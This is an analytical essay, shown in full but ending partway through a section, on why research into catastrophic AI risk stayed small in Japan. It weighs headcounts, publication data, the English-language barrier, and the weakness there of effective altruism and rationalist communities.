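# Why Research on Catastrophic AI Risk Stayed Small in Japan

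## How small is catastrophic AI risk research in Japan?

Catastrophic AI risk research is technical or policy research that aims to prevent very large-scale harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Some researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Others work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, or on rules that might stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. The field is small everywhere, and most of the organisations that fund it are in the United States and Britain.

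Japan has very little research on catastrophic AI risk. This seems odd, because the country has many researchers and takes an active part in international AI policy. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2024 the government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). Proposed explanations include the English-language barrier, university hiring, long-term employment in large firms, and the lack of a domestic frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. Another is the weakness in Japan of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where to do the most good, and of the rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong, where many early arguments about AI risk took shape. People in the field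 offer two competing explanations, that Japanese researchers see the risk differently and that there is too little money they can actually use. How much there is to explain depends on how small the field is, and estimates of its size vary surprisingly with who is counted.

### Catastrophic risk and broad AI safety

Much AI safety research has little to do with catastrophe. AI safety in the usual sense includes keeping a hospital's diagnostic model from failing on scans from a new machine and removing racial bias from a lending model. This wider field, which can be called broad AI safety research, covers robustness, fairness, explainability and security as well as alignment.

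Koichi Takahashi (2024) made a similar distinction in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*. He chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit run mainly by academics and researchers. He counted bias, copyright, privacy, fake news and fabricated facts among the urgent risks of current AI, and uncontrollable AI, AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and state surveillance among the catastrophic or long-term risks. He said the main focus had been on the urgent risks.

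The two classes differ in purpose more than in method. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, can help a bank that must explain its lending decisions or someone who wants to catch a model deceiving its overseers. A count by topic will therefore include much work unrelated to catastrophe, but counting only people who identify with the cause will miss anyone who does relevant work under another name.

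### From governance meetings to a research community

Work on AI governance began early in Japan. Takahashi dates the first academic initiatives to about 2015. In 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published draft guidelines for AI research and development, and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI followed in 2019. Takahashi was one of the ministry's experts, and in 2018 he wrote a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence.

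According to Esa Koskinen's August 2026 post *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, meetings about AI safety itself began in 2018 and became regular only after January 2023, when AI Safety Tokyo, a volunteer-run seminar group, was founded. Also in 2023, the alignment company Conjecture and the Tokyo firm Araya hosted the Japan Alignment Conference. AI Safety Tokyo hosted the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2024 and 2025, and the conference moved to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen estimates that Japan had about 80 AI safety events in the year before the post.

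Japanese officials and academics had worked on AI governance for about eight years before anyone met regularly to discuss AI safety. Their interest lay in other issues, and unfamiliarity with AI policy is unlikely to have held the field back. In June 2024, Takahashi still saw "relatively little attention towards long-term risks of AI in Japan" and only a minor presence of Japanese researchers in alignment. ALIGN then had about 100 active members on Slack and was about to launch the first Japanese-language introductory course on alignment.

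### Sixty researchers and hardly any salaries

Koskinen spent about 120 hours reviewing the finances and grant applications of Japanese AI safety groups. He is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups he counted, and he wrote his post to attract money to the field. He calls his figures "estimates by an interested party". The head counts in the table come from Koskinen, except the one for J-AISI.

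| Group | Main activity | People | Money for pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | technical safety research | about 35 researchers | almost none |
| Independent researchers | technical and governance research | about 25 researchers | almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | seminars, governance work, conferences | 6 board members | almost none |
| ALIGN | panel talks, outreach to researchers | 6 board members | almost none |
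| AGI Hub | public awareness | 4 board members | one employee at $1,250 a month |
| TARA Tokyo | teaching a technical safety course | 3 part-time assistants | about half a full-time post |
| Other groups | student chapters, hackathons, translation, events | about 25 part-time volunteers | almost none |

Shiba AI Lab's researchers and the independents number about 60, and nobody pays them for this work. Shiba has presented at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences, so not all of them are beginners. Organisers, teachers and other volunteers bring the total to about 104. Koskinen expects all these groups together to employ 2.5 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2027 if no new money arrives, and 44 if funders close the gap he describes. One FTE is a year of full-time work, whether by one person or several part-timers.

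Even 2.5 may overstate the research side. The current list shows pay only for one employee who works on public awareness and for the teaching assistants, with no salary for research.

Koskinen's list still seems to miss some paid work. Ajay, who replied to Koskinen in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, writes as a research engineer at a Tokyo AI-governance start-up. The firm is building an evaluation environment for frontier models under contract to J-AISI and the Cabinet Office. This paid work is close to catastrophic risk, but the list omits it. The list also omits Noeon Research, a Tokyo company that pursues interpretable general AI and co-hosted the 2026 conference in Oxford. ALIGN's directors, too, presumably do some of their writing about alignment on salaries that other employers pay them for other work. Takahashi holds posts at Keio University and at RIKEN, a national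 research institute, and his colleagues on the 2024 board included people at the University of Tokyo and at Araya.

The figure of 60 may instead be too high. Koskinen gives no hours for the unpaid researchers, and one person can belong to several groups. Ajay also does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches a cohort of more than 20 students in Tokyo, so he could appear in two lines of the table. If each of the 60 worked one day a week, which is a guess, they would amount to 12 FTEs.

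Koskinen also has an interest in what he reports. His table shows few paid posts and many capable people waiting for one, and both strengthen his appeal for funds. But he has published the spreadsheet behind the table and promised corrections, and Ajay, who argues at length that money is not the main problem, does not dispute the head counts. Perhaps the true number of paid posts outside government is five or ten, which would still be very small.

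### Nine hundred and thirty-one articles

Japan ranks more respectably in bibliometric data. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, found 931 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Japanese organisation. That puts Japan tenth in the world, with a share that ETO rounds to 2%. The United States had 11,829 articles, or 21%, which implies a world total of about 56,000 and a Japanese share of about 1.7%.

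The definition behind the count covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. According to ETO, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand using this definition, which they refined over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple rules, mostly keyword searches, to guess whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its corpus.

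This is a count of broad AI safety research, and ETO says it chose a broad definition on purpose. A paper on noise in camera images counts as much as one on loss of control. The definition also excludes some work on catastrophic risk, including research agendas and most public policy research. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a director of ALIGN, proposed a programme of "post-singularity symbiotic" research in 2024, which would probably not qualify because it is an agenda. The number of Japanese papers on catastrophic risk is almost certainly far lower than 931, but these exclusions mean that 931 is not a strict upper limit.

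The corpus is also limited to articles with English titles and abstracts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the data omit work published only in Chinese. They must also omit work published only in Japanese, so uncounted papers may explain some of Japan's apparent deficit.

Japan is not among the top ten countries for highly cited articles, but it may have missed the list by only a handful. ETO defines highly cited articles as the most-cited 10% from each year. If Japan's 931 articles matched the world average, about 93 would be highly cited. South Korea, in tenth place, had 99. Japan's articles averaged 26.9 citations each, compared with 28 for the world in ETO's slightly earlier data for 2018 to 2023. Japanese work on broad AI safety looks ordinary in quality and modest in volume.

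### How much should one expect?

Japan accounts for a little under 4% of world GDP at market exchange rates, so its 1.7% share of safety articles is somewhat less than half of what one would expect from the size of its economy.

GDP may well be too high a benchmark, because AI research is spread so unevenly. Using the open database OpenAlex, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) found that China produced nearly 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and that the United States and the European Union together produced less than 25%. All other countries, including India, whose share has risen substantially, produced the remaining two-fifths or so, which sets only a loose upper limit on Japan's share of all AI articles. Hung also splits the credit for an article among its authors' countries, whereas ETO gives each of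 those countries full credit.

Private AI investment gives a much lower benchmark. *AISIへの期待*, by the Cabinet Office official 齊藤 (2026), puts this investment in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. Japan's figure is about 0.6% of the total for the fifteen countries on the chart, so its 1.7% share of safety articles is higher than its share of investment. Investment is a poor proxy for research because it follows start-ups and data centres, but it does reflect Japan's weight in the industry.

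Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide were working on AI safety, about 600 on technical work and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. He listed the organisations he could find that focus on the safety of advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, and estimated the relevant staff at each from its website. Academics objected that this count leaves out many university researchers and several Chinese groups. It is also too high in places. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at one British centre, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. His lists include no Japanese organisations, not even J-AISI.

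Koskinen's 2.5 paid FTEs in Japan are 0.23% of the world total of 1,100, or one person in 440. However, the 2.5 is a projection for 2027, while the 1,100 is for 2025. If the world total kept growing by 20% a year, it would reach about 1,600 by 2027, and Japan's share would fall to 0.16%.

Whether to count J-AISI affects the result more than any other choice. Its secretary general said in Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that it had about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also hold another post. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, gives a total of 31. If those with another post spend half their time at J-AISI, it has about 25 FTEs, ten times the paid staff of every other group on Koskinen's list.

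It is unclear how many of the 25 work on catastrophic risk. The guides in J-AISI (2026), the institute's account of its own work, cover red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), evaluation, data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. Its working group on evaluation has sub-groups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. Little of this concerns loss of control. The Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or test models on its own, and had produced only guides for companies. Under the draft, the institute would grow to 60 and then 100 staff; the prime minister's goal is about 200. The draft also schedules tests of whether models can help make chemical or biological weapons, in the same entry as deepfakes and copyright.

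One way to discount J-AISI's headcount is to apply the fraction implied by McAleese's estimate for the British institute. He counted 75 FTEs there as relevant, roughly three-eighths of the little over 200 staff reported by the Cabinet Office. The same fraction of J-AISI would be about 9 FTEs. That is probably too high for now, because the British institute evaluates frontier models and J-AISI does not yet do so by itself.

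| Who counts in Japan | FTEs | As a share of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid staff outside J-AISI | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| The same, plus three-eighths of J-AISI | 12 | 1.1% |
| The same, plus all of J-AISI | 27.5 | 2.5% |
| All of J-AISI, plus 60 unpaid researchers at one day a week | 39.5 | 3.6% |

The estimate of Japan's share grows sixteenfold from the top row to the bottom. It reaches Japan's share of world GDP only if we count every official who edits a guide for companies as a researcher on catastrophic risk, and count volunteers in Japan but nowhere else. A fair estimate seems to be between 0.2% and 1%. Japan's share of world GDP is at least three or four times that, and possibly more than fifteen times.

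### Where in the chain the gap opens

A country can have little research on AI catastrophe because it does little AI research, because little of its AI research is about safety, or because little of its safety research is about catastrophe. Apart from some policy work, which ETO's definition handles badly, the amount is the product of three quantities:

catastrophic risk research = AI output × safety fraction × catastrophic fraction

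Here AI output is all the AI research Japan produces, the safety fraction is the proportion of that research that concerns broad safety, and the catastrophic fraction is the proportion of broad safety research that concerns catastrophic risk. Dividing each quantity by its world value and multiplying the three ratios gives Japan's share of the world's catastrophic risk research.

According to ETO's data, Japan produces about 1.7% of the world's AI safety research. That share depends on how much AI research Japan produces and what fraction of it concerns safety, but the data don't separate the two. Worldwide, about 2% of AI research concerns safety. If Japan produced AI research in proportion to its GDP, at 3.6% of the world total, only about 0.9% of its AI articles would concern safety, and Japanese researchers would be neglecting the subject. If Japan instead produced 1.7% of the world's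 AI research, its safety fraction would equal the world's, and its shortfall in safety research relative to GDP would come entirely from low AI output.

Japan's catastrophic fraction can be estimated from the table of FTEs, but only to an order of magnitude, because the estimate compares a share of jobs with a share of articles. If Japan has 0.23% of the world's catastrophic risk research and 1.7% of its broad safety research, its catastrophic fraction is about a seventh of the world's. Including three-eighths of J-AISI raises it to about two-thirds of the world's, and including the whole institute eliminates the deficit. On the narrow count, which excludes J-AISI, most of the gap is between broad safety and catastrophic risk research, where Japan's share falls by a factor of about seven. Its share of broad safety research is about half its share of the world economy.

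This matters because the explanations act at different points. If the language barrier reduces everything that Japanese scientists publish in English, it lowers AI output as a whole and cannot account for the factor of seven. To explain that factor, it would have to hinder research on catastrophic risk more than other AI research, which is possible because so much of the argument about catastrophe takes place on English-language forums. University hiring should work against new subjects in general. Under the traditional koza system, in which one full professor heads a small hierarchy of junior staff, a young researcher who wants to take up alignment or any other new branch of safety needs a professor who will accept it. Hiring would therefore lower both the safety fraction and the catastrophic fraction.

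Under long-term employment, large firms hire graduates and keep them until retirement. Engineers can still work on the robustness or security of their employer's products, but the practice discourages them from moving to a small non-profit, so it should lower the catastrophic fraction. The lack of a frontier lab would reduce AI output, at least of the most advanced kind, and would also lower the catastrophic fraction, because frontier labs employ safety teams. A weak effective-altruist and rationalist presence would affect almost entirely the catastrophic fraction, and so would a different attitude to the risk.

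Scarce money acts at the same point but should have a distinct effect, which is that some people do the work without pay. The count of sixty researchers and 2.5 paid posts closely fits that pattern, but it doesn't prove that scarce money is the cause. A field may also have many volunteers because few of them have yet produced a plan that a funder would back. Koskinen lists unclear research plans among the reasons people go without grants.

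### Three tests for an explanation

Nearly all of these explanations sound plausible when one looks at Japan alone, which is why each has to face the same tests.

The comparison test is whether the proposed cause distinguishes Japan from countries that have more of this research. English is a foreign language in Germany too, so the language barrier alone cannot explain why the two countries differ. The explanation might still hold in a stronger form, for instance if the barrier is much higher in Japan, but that would need separate evidence.

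The growth test is whether a proposed cause fits what has happened since 2023. Regular meetings began in January of that year, and by August 2026 Koskinen counted about 60 researchers. Neither the Japanese language nor the koza system changed in that time. Something constant can limit growth but can't cause it, so anyone who proposes such an explanation should be able to show that the growth came by a route the obstacle leaves open, such as volunteering or foreign residents. The test also has to allow for wider trends. Concern about AI grew worldwide in these years, and Japan's research output on broad AI safety had already increased by 130% between 2019 and 2024.

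The entrant test is whether a proposed cause matches what happened to people who tried to enter the field. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent safety research for six months, found that they could not get funding and left the field. He supposes that the real number is two to four times higher. This is direct evidence about funding, but it comes from someone who was seeking funding himself. It also concerns people from abroad, most of whom had no career in a Japanese firm or university to give up. The entrant test will always be weakest for obstacles that stop people before they try. For example, we can't learn anything from these departures about a doctoral student in Kyoto who never considered the subject, or whose supervisor talked them out of it.

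## Does the English-language barrier keep Japanese researchers out?

English could hinder Japanese researchers at four points: reading the literature, writing papers, joining the forums and fellowships where the field finds recruits, and applying for money from abroad. The language barrier can also stop people from ever applying for a fellowship or grant, because someone who has never read the arguments about AI catastrophe has no reason to apply.

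Chemists and alignment researchers in Japan both have to read and write English papers, but trouble with English forums and foreign grants should harm AI risk research more than most fields. A chemistry student can find Japanese professors, textbooks and grants, and may get quite far without holding a conversation in English. A newcomer to AI risk had to follow long English posts on LessWrong, along with the objections and replies in the comments. Informal argument in a foreign language is harder to follow than a journal article, so even the reading was probably harder than in chemistry.

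### Ninety-sixth out of 123

The usual evidence that Japan has an exceptionally high barrier is the annual English Proficiency Index from EF Education First, a Swiss company that sells language courses. Nippon.com's *Very Low Proficiency* reports that EF placed Japan 96th out of 123 countries and regions in 2025, in the lowest of its five bands. Germany was 4th, South Korea 48th and China 86th. EF's announcement of the latest edition, *Global English Proficiency Declines for Fifth Consecutive Year, New Report Finds* (2026), reports that Japan's decline has continued.

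Japan's rank in the EF English Proficiency Index fell for the eleventh year in a row in 2025 (SoraNews24, *Japan's EF English Proficiency Index rank drops for 11th straight year*, 2025). Japan came 14th in 2011, when EF ranked 40 countries. It has since dropped 82 places, but the list has gained 83 entries, so the rank alone can't show whether Japanese people's English has got worse.

EF Education First's *EF EPI Fact Sheet Japan* breaks the 2025 result down by skill: 454 for reading, 437 for listening, 394 for writing and 393 for speaking. Japan's overall score of 446 matches the average of reading and listening alone, so the ranking probably takes little account of speaking. Japan's test takers do poorly at all four skills, but their 61-point gap between reading and speaking in 2025 was close to the worldwide average of 57 points in the 2026 edition.

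It is doubtful how far any of this applies to Japanese researchers. *Criticising Rankings in English Language Education*, by Terasawa, Okuzumi and Urano, points out that EF tests only volunteers and publishes almost nothing about who they are. Nobody can use the result as an official certificate, so the people who take the test are probably an unusual group. Those who already work or study in English have little reason to take it. If they are more likely to skip it in some countries than in others, the rankings shift for reasons unrelated to ability, and a lower score this year may only mean that weaker speakers took the test.

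The EF index misses people such as a machine-learning student in Tokyo who reads English papers every day. The OECD planned a proper test of foreign-language skills, with random samples of pupils, for its 2025 PISA survey, but the Japanese government decided not to take part in the test. The EF ranking makes it plausible that English is a bigger obstacle in Japan than in Germany, which is the stronger form of the language explanation, but it doesn't show how much bigger the obstacle is for scientists.

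### What English costs a scientist

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) is a better guide to researchers. The team surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, 294 of them Japanese. Respondents reported how long they had taken to read their most recent English paper, draft their latest article and prepare their latest talk. The team grouped the nationalities by English proficiency, partly using EF's index. Japan was in the low-proficiency group with Bangladesh and Nepal, while Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine were in the moderate group. The figures below are for people who had published one paper in English, and the extra time is relative to native speakers.

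| Cost of working in English | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Extra time to draft a paper | – | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 93.7% | 38.0% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Journals often or always ask for better English | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

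The low-proficiency group did clearly worse than the moderate one only at reading. It lost less time on drafts and talks, and had about the same trouble with journals. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that writing in English holds Japanese scientists back more than Spanish ones, though reading might. Amano and colleagues estimate that reading in English can take a doctoral student up to 19.1 extra working days a year.

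These averages may understate the figures for Japanese respondents, even though they made up 61% of the low-proficiency group. People from poorer countries seemed to have less trouble with reading and conferences, perhaps because only those educated in English had become scientists there. Japanese respondents also tended to pay professional editors, a cost not included in a count of drafting days. The survey covered only people who had published at least one English paper as first author, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before then. One Japanese woman in her forties wrote that without the language barrier she could have contributed far more to ecology.

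Someone who needs 90.8% more time to read a paper reads 52% as many papers in the same number of hours, and someone who needs 29.8% more time to write a draft writes 77% as many. If a beginner's output fell in proportion to both, it would be roughly 40% of a native speaker's, though that estimate is surely too pessimistic. The loss would affect someone working on the robustness of medical software as much as someone working on loss of control, so the extra time spent reading and writing in English can't explain the sevenfold difference between Japan's shares of broad safety and catastrophic risk research.

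### Japanese work in other English-language fields

Japanese scientists publish in English in fields including ecology and machine learning. Amano and colleagues found 294 Japanese respondents, each of whom had written a paper in English, through just two mailing lists. The 931 Japanese articles in ETO's count of broad AI safety research were also in English, although foreign co-authors may have handled the language in many of them. Even so, Japan has hundreds of AI researchers who can write a safety paper in English, alone or with help, but few of them work on catastrophic risk.

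The small Japanese alignment community has also produced technical work in English, including Shiba AI Lab's presentations at ICML and ICLR. Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN, has studied when a language model learns structure in its training data. He used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded and alignment researchers abroad have also adopted. In 2024, Takahashi listed this project among ALIGN's recent research.

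A country can also excel at AI research despite low English proficiency. China ranks only ten places above Japan in EF's index and publishes more on AI than any other country. If English matters more for research on catastrophic risk than for other AI research, the reason must be something other than papers.

### An answer after eighteen months

In 2023 Shoka Kadoi asked on LessWrong how to promote AI alignment in Japan. Several people replied, mostly in English. Kadoi answered them nearly a year and a half later, probably in September 2024. Kadoi apologised for the delay, explained, "I do not speak fluent English", and had used the translation program DeepL to produce the English text.

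This is only one person, who may have had other reasons to wait, but the case illustrates how a forum can exclude people unintentionally. A journal will still consider a paper that took three extra weeks to write, but a discussion thread usually ends within days, and a newcomer who can't keep up misses the replies, the private messages and the chance to become known. DeepL could already translate Japanese when Kadoi asked the question, so the obstacle was not a lack of software.

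By the time of the reply, Japanese speakers could also talk on ALIGN's Slack, where discussions covered existential risk among other subjects. Kadoi said that these discussions were mainly in Japanese and that ALIGN's webinars used both Japanese and English. ALIGN's introductory course was due to start on 10 July 2024. If it was the first in Japanese, as Takahashi said, Japanese speakers had no organised introduction in their own language until a year and a half after AI Safety Tokyo began its seminars.

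In 2026 Koskinen still called the community fragmented, with mixed levels of English and Japanese. TARA Tokyo, which runs a safety course called ARENA, has difficulty partly because Japan has few English-speaking student groups. Many Japanese politicians and officials want to learn more about AI risk but have too little to read in Japanese. Foreign residents can talk to funders in California, and Japanese academics can talk to the ministries, but neither group can easily do both. With only about 60 unpaid researchers in the country, any division by language leaves people with few colleagues to learn from.

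Amano and colleagues' results on conferences suggest that a field loses many potential members when it recruits through conversation. About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish respondents often or always stayed away from English-language conferences because they lacked confidence in their English, and about half avoided giving talks. In the low-proficiency group, more than 65% of early-career researchers often or always found it hard to explain their work confidently. The conference figures show that many scientists who can write a paper in English avoid speaking it in public, but they combine Japan with Spain, so they don't show that Japan is worse off. A Japanese chemist who avoids speaking English can still rely on a publication list and a well-known supervisor, but someone entering a field with almost no Japanese professors has to introduce themselves to strangers.

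This is the most convincing version of the language explanation, and it could account for part of the factor of seven. It is hard to say how large a part, because people who share a language also tend to have friends in common and belong to the same movements. A Japanese researcher who spoke perfect English in 2015 might still never have met anyone who worried about AI catastrophe.

The evidence on grants is clearer, and it mostly suggests that language isn't the barrier. Koskinen lists language among the reasons that some people in Japan don't know foreign funding exists, so it does stop some of them before they apply. But some of the overseas researchers who left the field for lack of funding had completed ARENA or MATS (a mentoring programme for alignment researchers), which both run in English, so trouble with English application forms is very unlikely to be why they failed. A Japanese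 applicant with fluent English would have faced the same difficulties.

### What machine translation has changed

Amano and colleagues ran their survey between June and October 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, researchers in all eight countries used machine translation fairly little. By 2026, a language model can translate a long forum post in seconds, explain its jargon and turn a Japanese draft into good English. A repeat of the survey would probably find a much smaller disadvantage in reading and drafting, though how much smaller is unknown without new data. Reading was the only activity in which the low-proficiency group had a clear extra handicap, so Japanese researchers may have gained more from these tools than Spanish ones.

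If reading English had been the main obstacle, cheap translation should have brought Japanese researchers into the field from 2023 on. The field did grow in those years, but interest in AI risk was growing everywhere, so the timing is weak evidence that translation was the cause. Koskinen counted 60 researchers, but his post does not give their first languages. A large share of native Japanese speakers would suggest that easier reading had mattered, while a majority from abroad would mean that the field grew mainly by adding people who had not faced the language barrier.

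Translation has not ended the shortage of Japanese material. Volunteers in several small groups translate texts about AI safety, and software must have made that work much faster, yet Koskinen still reported the shortage in August 2026. Turning an essay written for LessWrong readers into a useful briefing for a member of the Diet takes more than translation. Someone has to choose what matters to Japanese policy and rewrite it, and hardly anyone is paid to do that.

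AI translation has probably changed conversation less than reading. In its Japanese-language report *EF英語能力指数* (2025), EF Education First accepts that AI translation gives people wider access to international research. But it argues that AI cannot reproduce the spontaneity, humour and feeling of human conversation, and that delays make translated conversation seem mechanical. Shiozaki (2026), in *Eighty-nine percent of HR leaders in Japan…*, uses a survey for the TOEIC English test to argue that AI makes English more necessary at work. EF sells language courses, and Shiozaki manages the Japanese business of ETS, the company behind TOEIC, so both have a commercial interest in their conclusions. The survey also covered HR leaders rather than researchers. EF's argument about conversation is still plausible, although the delays are a technical problem that may soon disappear.

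Translation software is less useful for deciding which researchers to trust. Koskinen wants a Japanese non-profit to collect money from foreign funders and pass it on to local groups, partly because an organisation that already knew the applicants could judge them much more easily. A funder in San Francisco can now read a Japanese proposal in English within a minute, but still won't know whether its author finishes projects or whom to ask about that person. Kadoi invited LessWrong readers to translate the Japanese writing on Yamakawa's post-singularity symbiosis programme into their own languages, "as we usually do". Software makes that easy for anything on the open web, but outsiders still can't see the discussions on ALIGN's Slack, where they might learn which members to back.

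## Did it matter that effective altruism and the rationalist community were weak in Japan?

For most of the 2010s, hardly any universities taught catastrophic AI risk and very few employers advertised jobs in it. Effective altruists and rationalists in Britain and the United States created their own ways into the field. Japan had few of these before 2023, so even a researcher there who read English easily and worried about AI might have found nobody to work with.

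### From a blog post to a salary

A typical newcomer in Oxford or Berkeley first read the argument that advanced AI might escape human control, often on LessWrong or in a book that a friend recommended. They could then debate it in a student group. These groups ran introductory "fellowships", which were unpaid weekly reading courses. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that effective altruists founded in Britain, told readers which problems it thought most important and how to start working on them. Aspiring researchers could take a course in AI safety and apply to a mentoring programme, where an established researcher supervised their first project. Funders within the movement made small grants to people with no job or degree in the subject, and a good first project could lead to a post at a non-profit or a lab.

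Personal connections helped people move from one step to the next. The organizer of a reading group could recommend a member to a mentor, and the mentor could later vouch for the member to a funder.

In a mid-2024 talk to ALIGN, Ryan Kidd said he became interested in AI safety during a physics doctorate in Brisbane and found no real route into the field for new researchers. He joined the five-person pilot round of the mentoring programme MATS, then helped to run it. By the time of the talk, MATS had supported 213 people and was about to take 90 in each of two rounds a year. Some had gone on to the British AI Safety Institute, including its head of autonomous systems. Kidd had also become a grant-maker, with $250,000 to give away that year. MATS began only in 2022, so Japan was not decades behind in mentoring new researchers. The English-speaking countries had a longer lead in developing arguments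 about AI risk and forming groups around them, which gave MATS its applicants.

The route could also begin in Asia. In *BrianTan's Shortform*, Brian Tan recalled finding the 80,000 Hours website in 2017 while helping to organise a careers conference. He later co-founded the effective-altruist group in the Philippines and received a grant for it from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. English is an official language in the Philippines, so the website needed no translation.

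MATS had no participants from Japan in 2024, but that is weak evidence by itself. Even if Japan had filled 1.7% of places, its share of articles on broad AI safety, a round of 90 would have had about a one-in-five chance of including nobody from Japan. Ryuichi Maruyama, who hosted Kidd's talk, said there were few potential applicants because few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment in the first place.

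### Seven core members

Effective Altruism Japan (EA Japan) had about seven active core members in late 2023, according to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau, Obeyesekere and colleagues, 2023). The movement's infrastructure fund paid two part-time organisers, Anneke Pogarell and Masayuki Nagai, and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid a team of translators. Pogarell was also working on a doctorate while she held a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to an event notice from TEAMWORK, a venue that hosts talks on effective altruism.

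In March 2023 EA Japan held a student conference with about 30 people. It had also just run its first introductory fellowship in Japanese and a Japanese study group on the fundamentals of AI safety. Japanese speakers therefore had an organised introduction some months before the ALIGN course that Takahashi called the first. Hong Kong, with about a sixteenth of Japan's population, already had an EA group in 2015, and 107 people had taken the group's introductory fellowship since 2020.

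Translations came at about the same time. EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Japanese* lists dozens that EA Japan posted in July and August 2023. Seven texts about AI appeared on 16 and 17 August, including an explanation of why alignment might be hard with modern deep learning and a career review for AI safety researchers. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", a well-known LessWrong essay, appeared the same week. The 80,000 Hours career guide followed in July 2024 and is the newest item on the list. Most of these posts have two or three points from readers and no comments. However, few people would look for Japanese texts on an English-language forum, and EA Japan also put the handbook on its own website.

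| Step | Britain and the United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | LessWrong, books and essays in English | many of the main essays in Japanese from August 2023 |
| Joining a group | many university and city groups | about seven core members in late 2023 |
| Taking a course | regular courses, online and in student groups | a study group in 2023, ALIGN's course in 2024 |
| Working with a mentor | MATS and similar programmes | nobody from Japan at MATS in mid-2024 |
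| Earning a living | small grants, then non-profits, labs and government | almost no paid research posts outside government in 2026 |

Surveys of the two movements also suggest that Japan had very few members. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and about 20% lived outside Europe and the United States. Canada and Australia made up 8.7 points of that 20%, and low- and middle-income countries roughly 7, which leaves about 4% for Japan, Israel, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and several other places combined. The survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, so about 80 lived in all these places together. If Japan had matched the American rate per head, it alone would have had about 230.

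Rationalists were even scarcer. In LessWrong's survey for 2023, 552 people gave a country. The published results mostly grouped countries with three or fewer respondents under "other" and did not list Japan separately, so probably no more than three respondents, or about 0.5%, lived there. Respondents most often discovered the site through an online Harry Potter fan novel in English, which 28.5% named. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists later rounds for 2024 and 2025, and Japan's share may have risen since 2023. Both movements survey volunteers in English, and Elsey and Moss warn that local organisers can raise a country's numbers by urging members to take part. The surveys could easily miss a Japanese speaker who read the handbook in translation, but they are very unlikely to have missed a large community.

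### The engineer who knocked on doors

Blaine Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who knew Japanese well, tried to supply some of what was missing by founding AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. In a later application for retrospective funding, he described the group's first year and wrote that, as far as he knew "after some light research", he had been the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety.

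Rogers was wrong about that, since meetings on AI safety in Japan had begun in 2018. But he lived in Tokyo, spoke Japanese and was looking for others interested in the subject, and he still didn't find them. Someone with the same interest in London could have found a group quickly. The few interested people in Japan seem to have been poorly connected, especially between foreign residents and Japanese academics.

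Rogers invited people to lunch and ran a weekly seminar on AI safety papers. In the first year he held 47 sessions, each with 4 to 13 people and an average of 7. Of the 52 people who came, 31 returned at least once, and those 31 attended about ten sessions each on average. Attendees included staff from Google, Amazon and Rakuten and academics from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who founded LessWrong, gave a guest lecture. Rogers also spoke to the general public, undergraduates and lawyers, and began to organise the first Technical AI Safety Conference.

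He paid for all this himself. In the application he noted that Open Philanthropy offered organisers of some university groups $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and he thought his group had done as well as the ones he knew.

Rogers reported that the seminar had turned at least four mid-career professionals and academics into highly engaged effective altruists. One was working closely with ALIGN. Another had helped to teach a course on AI governance and was starting an organisation to spread good safety practice among AI companies. A third was still exploring a move to safety research, and the fourth was still looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large labs. This is a good result for a year of unpaid evening seminars, but it does not amount to four new researchers. Rogers was also using these numbers to ask for funding. When a reader asked how much of the value was due to him, he claimed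 full credit for the group's own results. Costigan, the founder of EA Japan, supported the claim and disclosed that the two were friends.

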